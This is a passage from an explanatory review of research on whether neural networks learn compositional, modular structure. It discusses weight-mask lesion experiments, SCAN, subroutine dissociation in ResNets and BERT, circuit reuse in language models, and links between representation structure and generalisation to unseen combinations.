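A low error can also be uninformative, because a network that gives every object the same number has an error of zero. Andreas saw something similar in small image networks that learned concepts such as "digit 8 on a black background". The error was low at the start of training, when the representations contained little information about the input, then rose as they became more informative, and fell again later. Some kinds of representation are also easier to decompose than others, whatever the parts. *Locality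 and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes, much like comparing a cluster with random groups.

With suitable inputs, the measure can reflect human judgements of compositionality. Andreas applied it to word vectors for pairs of nouns and found that the error was lower for pairs that people had rated as more literal. The correlation was significant but modest (−0.34). "Polo shirt" and "application form" had some of the lowest errors, while "nest egg" and "lip service" had some of the highest.

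*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the measure to language models. It takes the vectors for a phrase's parts from the model itself, instead of choosing whatever vectors fit best, and searches for the function that best predicts the vector for the whole phrase. This test is stricter because it must use the model's own vectors for those words by themselves. Simple functions predicted the phrase vectors fairly well, but their accuracy was mostly unrelated to how compositional people judged a phrase to be.

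Tree reconstruction error does not show which weights combine the parts. A network could have compositional representations and still compute each one with its own set of weights.

### Learning to add twice

Csordás and colleagues used their weight masks to test the claim about computation on problems where they knew how the work could sensibly be divided. In the first, a network received two two-digit numbers and a signal to add or multiply them, and had to output the last two digits of the result. The researchers learned one mask for addition and another for multiplication. The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. Multiplication also needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

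The second problem used one operation twice. Given $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the network had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use the same hidden weights for both pairs. A feedforward network processes its inputs in a single pass and can't do this for both pairs at the same time, so the researchers gave it one pair at a time and set the other inputs to zero. They also tested an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers.

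They then inverted each mask to remove the weights it had selected. Guessing would give about 1%.

| Problem | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that task | Accuracy on the other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
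| Two sums | Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Two sums | Feedforward | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| Two sums | LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| Two sums | LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

This is nearly the opposite of what an engineer would want. The two different operations share so many weights that removing one usually ruins the other, while the two identical operations share hardly any. The networks seem to share weights between tasks that use the same input and output units, rather than between tasks that require the same calculation.

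Part of the separation between the sums is trivial, because each has its own connections to the input and output. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the lesion in the hidden layers only, keeping all the input and output weights that the full task needs. The feedforward network's accuracy fell to 7% to 8% on the sum whose weights they had removed, and was 62% to 63% on the other sum. The hidden layers are therefore largely separate, though less cleanly than the table suggests.

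A variation that left the input and output layers intact is harder to interpret. The feedforward network did both sums with about 90% accuracy, including the one whose hidden weights were missing. Apparently it had spare routes for that sum, which the mask hadn't selected because one route was enough.

The method can detect sharing when it exists. The researchers took a trained network and copied the input and output weights of one sum over those of the other, so that the two sums were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

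Networks also reused few weights when they learned several tasks in sequence. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled in a new but fixed way. A new first layer could undo the shuffling, so the network could have reused all its later layers. Instead, each new task shared under 20% of its weights with earlier tasks until the network began to run out of free weights. Sharing rose a lot when the masks were initially biased strongly towards weights already in use. These networks can evidently reuse weights, but ordinary training does little to encourage it.

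Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is in routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format and then send each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the same weights move and transform information, so training has to get both right together. Learning addition again may be easier. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but the experiment with copied weights fits it, since the hidden layers could compute both sums once the routing had been done by hand.

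### Commands that share a rule

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, is a set of artificial commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions ("JUMP JUMP"). It comes with several ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets. In one, the network sees "jump" only by itself during training but sees other verbs in many combinations, and the test consists of combinations with "jump". In another, the test commands require longer sequences of actions than the training commands. The networks of the time did badly on both.

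A network might fail in this way because it learned a general rule for "twice" but had too little evidence to learn that "jump" is a verb like "walk", or because it has no general rule, only patterns for particular commands. To distinguish these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a small transformer on commands of every kind, so that both could do the whole task. They then learned a mask using only the restricted training set, for example the one where "jump" appears alone. If the network applied a single rule to all verbs, a mask learned from this set should preserve that rule, and the masked network should still handle "jump twice".

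Accuracy on the held-out commands fell sharply, though it stayed above that of networks trained only on the restricted set. In the LSTM, the mask for the "jump" set had removed almost half of the output weights for the action JUMP. The researchers conclude that the networks recognise patterns that call for a particular action rather than manipulating the words by rule. They found a similar fall on school mathematics problems, including differentiation and sorting, when they learned a mask on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Some of the hard sets also contain easy questions, so the size of that fall means little.

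This evidence for pattern matching is weaker than it appears because masks keep as few weights as possible. If "jump" appears only on its own, the mask can keep a shortcut for that one command and discard the weights that connect "jump" to a general rule for "twice", even if the complete network uses that rule. Some weights matter only for particular combinations, but a few of them might link a word to a shared rule.

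SCAN is no longer a difficult test for large language models. Denny Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reached at least 99% accuracy on every version, including the one with longer sequences, by giving a model 14 worked examples. They prompted the model to break each command into simpler ones first, which supplied some of the decomposition that the smaller networks had to learn. The result shows that a model can apply such rules, but not that training organises a network's weights around them.

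### Two subroutines in one task

Lepori and colleagues looked for a more modest kind of compositional structure, in which a network breaks a single task into steps and uses a separate subnetwork for each. Their networks had to find the odd one out among four pictures. In one task, three of the pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth did not. A network could solve the task with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a template for the complete arrangement.

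To test whether the network has separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", the researchers learned a weight mask on a version of the task where only "inside" matters and the shapes may or may not touch. If it does, the resulting subnetwork should do better when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" part of the rule than when it breaks only the "touching" part. Once they remove that subnetwork, the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern.

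They did this for both subroutines of three visual rules, which combined "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. The image networks were a ResNet50 and a wider version of it. For language they used BERT-Small, a four-layer text model, and rules about whether two words in a sentence, such as a subject and its verb, are singular or plural. They usually had three trained networks for each rule and architecture, and nearly all solved the complete task with over 99% accuracy. The researchers also tried vision transformers, but none learned any of the tasks well enough to analyse.

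They don't give an overall share of models that passed. Their statistical tests cover 16 combinations of architecture, rule and subroutine, and the results differ greatly between the two halves of the test.

| Test | Significant results, image networks | Significant results, language networks |
|---|---|---|
| The subnetwork does its own subroutine better than the other | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |
| Removing it hurts its own subroutine more than the other | 5 of 12 | 3 of 4 |

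The first row is weak evidence, because masks on networks with random weights could also learn to respond to one property and ignore the other. The second row is stronger evidence, because removing the parts of a random network that its mask selected didn't produce the same pattern. Random ResNets fell to chance on both subroutines, and random BERT models often got worse at the wrong one.

A double dissociation requires both subroutines of a rule to pass the second test. This happened in two of the eight pairings of rule and architecture: the ResNet50 with "inside" and number, and BERT-Small with reflexive pronouns ("himself", "themselves") and the nouns they refer to. More of the networks may be modular than this suggests, since each pairing had only three networks. In other cases, only one subroutine was separable. When a ResNet50 combined touching with number, for example, removing the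 subnetwork for touching was selective, but removing the one for number was not.

In two of the three networks, that subnetwork for touching contained between 31% and 43% of the weights searched, whereas the subnetworks for number contained under 10%. Lepori and colleagues describe the touching subnetwork as small, but their counts don't support this, and a subroutine can apparently be separable even when it uses a large share of the weights.

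The way they chose the masks also favours a positive result. For every network and subroutine, they tried up to 24 settings of the mask training and kept the one for which removing the mask had the most selective effect on validation examples. The random networks used the settings chosen for the trained networks. A fairer control would repeat the search for each random network.

When BERT-Small started from weights pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, removing a subnetwork had a more selective effect, and repeated searches gave more similar results. Pretraining made no clear difference to the ResNets, but they were pretrained only on pictures from the experiment itself. The benefit for BERT-Small might therefore come from broad training data rather than from anything special about language.

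These results and those of Csordás and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies test different properties. Separate subnetworks for "inside" and "touching" show specialisation and composition within one task, whereas the networks trained on two sums failed to reuse a subnetwork. Each "inside" network learned only one rule, so nobody checked whether its "inside" subnetwork would serve another. Lepori and colleagues add that the SCAN experiments did not test for a subnetwork for a single operation, such as repeating an action, so they can't rule one out.

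One experiment could connect the two by training a single network on both "inside and touching" and "inside and number", with a signal indicating which rule applies. The researcher would find the "inside" subnetwork using the first rule, remove it, and test whether the network could still detect "inside" under the second. If it could, the network would have learned "inside" separately for each rule.

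### Reusing a result or reusing an operation

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of reuse. A network reuses a result if it computes something once and several later parts use it, as with the wheel detector that serves both "car" and "bicycle". It reuses an operation if it applies the same calculation to different inputs, as a single adder for $a+b$ and $c+d$ would.

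An ordinary network can easily reuse a result, since any unit can send its activation to every unit in the next layer, but reusing an operation is hard. Information follows fixed connections, so applying the same calculation to different input units requires different weights. This explains why image classifiers share features between classes while the arithmetic networks learned addition twice. It also suggests that whether a network reuses operations depends on its architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same operations at every position in an image by design, and the networks in *Break It Down* process all four pictures with the same weights.

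Transformers do something similar with text by applying the same weights to every token, but Csordás and colleagues point out that this sharing only works within a layer. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$, because it can compute them in the same layer. In $a \times b \times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights.

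Studies of language models have since found components that several tasks share. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in a medium-sized version of GPT-2: completing a sentence with the right person's name, and giving the colour of an object from a list. They traced which attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) each task depends on, and found an overlap of about 78%. The model did poorly on the colour task, partly because some of the heads it used for names weren't playing the same role. Making four heads behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good causal evidence of a shared mechanism, although both tasks involve choosing one of several words in the text and copying it or something about it.

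*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on arithmetic. It describes a component in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and helps it produce an answer ending in 5. The same component is active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as when the model has to work out a journal article's year from its volume number. So the model seems to use part of its adding mechanism in very different contexts. However, the researchers found the component in a simplified replacement model, built to approximate the original's activity. They also examined only some contexts, and the model might have other ways of adding.

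I would expect both findings to hold in other large models, but neither measures how much of a model's total computation is reused.

### Recovering a known hierarchy

All of these tests require a researcher to name the subtasks in advance. Patil and colleagues tried to recover the subtasks from the network alone. They used logical functions with a known structure, built from AND, OR and NOT. In some functions, separate groups of inputs fed separate sub-functions, and in others, several outputs depended on the same intermediate result.

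Ordinary training didn't produce networks with a matching structure. One function had four inputs and four outputs, and the first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs. To measure how strongly input $i$ connects to output $j$, the researchers multiplied the sizes of the weights along each path between them and added up the products:

$$\pi(i,j) = \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\;\prod_{w \in \text{path}} |w|$$

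The irrelevant connections were clearly weaker than the relevant ones in networks with one hidden layer, but not in any of the six networks with two or three. The formula ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether strong irrelevant paths cancel each other out, as they must to some extent in a network that gives the right answers. The structure was therefore missing from the deeper networks' connections, although their outputs still depended on the right inputs.

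The researchers then repeatedly deleted the hidden units whose removal would change the loss least, retraining after each round, until accuracy fell. Next, they did the same with the smallest weights. The order matters because pruning weights first thins out every unit's connections, which prevents a shared sub-function that needs dense connections from forming in a few units.

To find modules in what remained, they grouped units in each layer that led to the same later units. They then joined two groups in neighbouring layers if nearly all the connections leaving the first went to the second and nearly all those entering the second came from the first. They could compare the resulting structural modules with the sub-functions they had put into the task.

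The method worked well on logical functions when the network had more layers than the function had levels. It also worked on a task with two handwritten digits side by side and separate outputs for each. In 33 of 36 trials, the pruned network split into two completely separate modules, one per digit. This is an easy case because the two halves of the problem are independent, but it shows that grouping by wiring, by input and by output can all produce the same modules when the task divides cleanly.

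The failures are more informative about ordinary tasks:

- If the network has too few layers, it merges levels of the hierarchy. For a function with five levels, shallower networks still separated the input sub-functions but combined the intermediate and output ones.
- If two sub-functions share many of their inputs, the method often puts their units into one module.
- If only a few outputs use a sub-function, the network may compute what each output needs directly, and the shared part disappears.
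- In a harder digit task, with three logical outputs computed from the binary digits of two handwritten numbers, the method usually found the output modules and, in deeper networks, the input modules. It rarely separated the middle layers.

The first of these is also a problem for the idea of a correct decomposition. The same logical function can be drawn as different graphs with different numbers of levels, so a shallow network with fewer modules isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers also removed units and weights until only the essential ones were left, so the modules describe a compact way of solving the task, and the original network may have solved it quite differently. They used looser thresholds for joining groups in the digit tasks than in the logical ones, and someone without a known answer to check against wouldn't know which to choose.

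### New combinations of familiar parts

Compositional structure should help a network handle combinations it has never seen, which is the practical reason for wanting it. Andreas tested this with 100 pairs of networks that had to develop a code. In each pair, a speaker network received two objects, each with two attributes, and sent a short string of characters to a listener network, which had to identify the objects. Training excluded a third of the possible combinations.

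Pairs whose codes had a lower tree reconstruction error showed a smaller gap between their scores on familiar and new combinations (a correlation of 0.50 between error and gap). But they also tended to have lower scores overall (0.57 between error and score). Many of the most "compositional" codes were useless. In some, for example, the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw, so the pair's score had little room to fall on new combinations. Both correlations remained when Andreas looked only at pairs that scored above 0.5 on new combinations, though the second was weaker.

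Codes with quite different structure could also generalise about equally well. One successful pair had an error of 4.30 and scored 0.61 on new combinations, while another had an error of 2.96 and scored 0.59. A low error is therefore not necessary for this level of generalisation, at least when error is measured with the simple combination rule.

More recent work on image models argues that a particular structure is necessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from three conditions that a model should meet if it is to generalise to unseen combinations, which they call divisibility, transferability and stability. They prove that under standard training, a model that meets these conditions must represent a combination as a sum, with one term per concept:

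$$e(\text{red},\text{car}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{car}}$$

The terms for different concepts must also be orthogonal, so that changing the colour moves the representation at right angles to any movement caused by changing the object. If a classifier reads colour from one direction, and changing the object never moves the representation along that direction, the classifier will recognise red just as well on an object that never appeared in red during training.

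Orthogonality also limits how many concepts a model can combine in this way. A representation with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 concepts at right angles to each other, and fewer if some concepts need several dimensions. A model can exceed this limit through superposition, but then the concepts are no longer all at exact right angles.

Uselis and colleagues also examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The representations partly fitted the predicted form. Sums of one term per concept explained some of their structure, and the terms for different concepts were nearly orthogonal. Models that fitted the form better also did better on unseen combinations. This is the clearest recent evidence linking the structure of representations to generalisation, but it is a correlation, and a better-trained model might improve on both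 for other reasons. The proof shows that the structure is necessary under the proof's conditions, but does not show that it is sufficient. It is compatible with the results of the communication games, where the codes handled new combinations only moderately well and the conditions may not have held.

*The role of disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence that representing parts separately isn't enough for a network to handle new combinations of them. A representation is "disentangled" if each of its dimensions corresponds to one factor, such as an object's shape, colour or position. The researchers trained networks to compress and reconstruct simple pictures, leaving out some combinations of factors. The networks reconstructed the missing combinations poorly unless these were very close to ones they had seen, and more disentangled networks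 did no better. The result was the same when the researchers skipped the compression and gave the reconstructing network perfectly disentangled factors as input.

That last control suggests that the problem is in the part of the network that turns the representation into a picture. A network can represent "red" and "square" cleanly and still fail to draw a red square, because that part has learned particular combinations. Disentangling the representation therefore supports the first of the three claims but leaves the other two open.

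Modules can help a network generalise, but only if they are connected in the right way. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) trained networks to answer questions about how two letters or digits in a picture were related, for example whether one was to the left of the other. In the training questions, each symbol appeared with only a few others. Networks with a module for each symbol and relation answered questions about new pairs almost perfectly when the modules were connected in a tree that matched the question, but poorly when they were connected in a chain. When the layout was learned during training, the result was often one that didn't generalise.

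Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, found a similar problem with networks that learn which module to use for each input. On artificial data with known rules, modular networks did best when the researchers assigned each rule to its own module. When the networks had to learn the assignment, they often used a few modules for everything or spread one rule over several, and lost much of the advantage.
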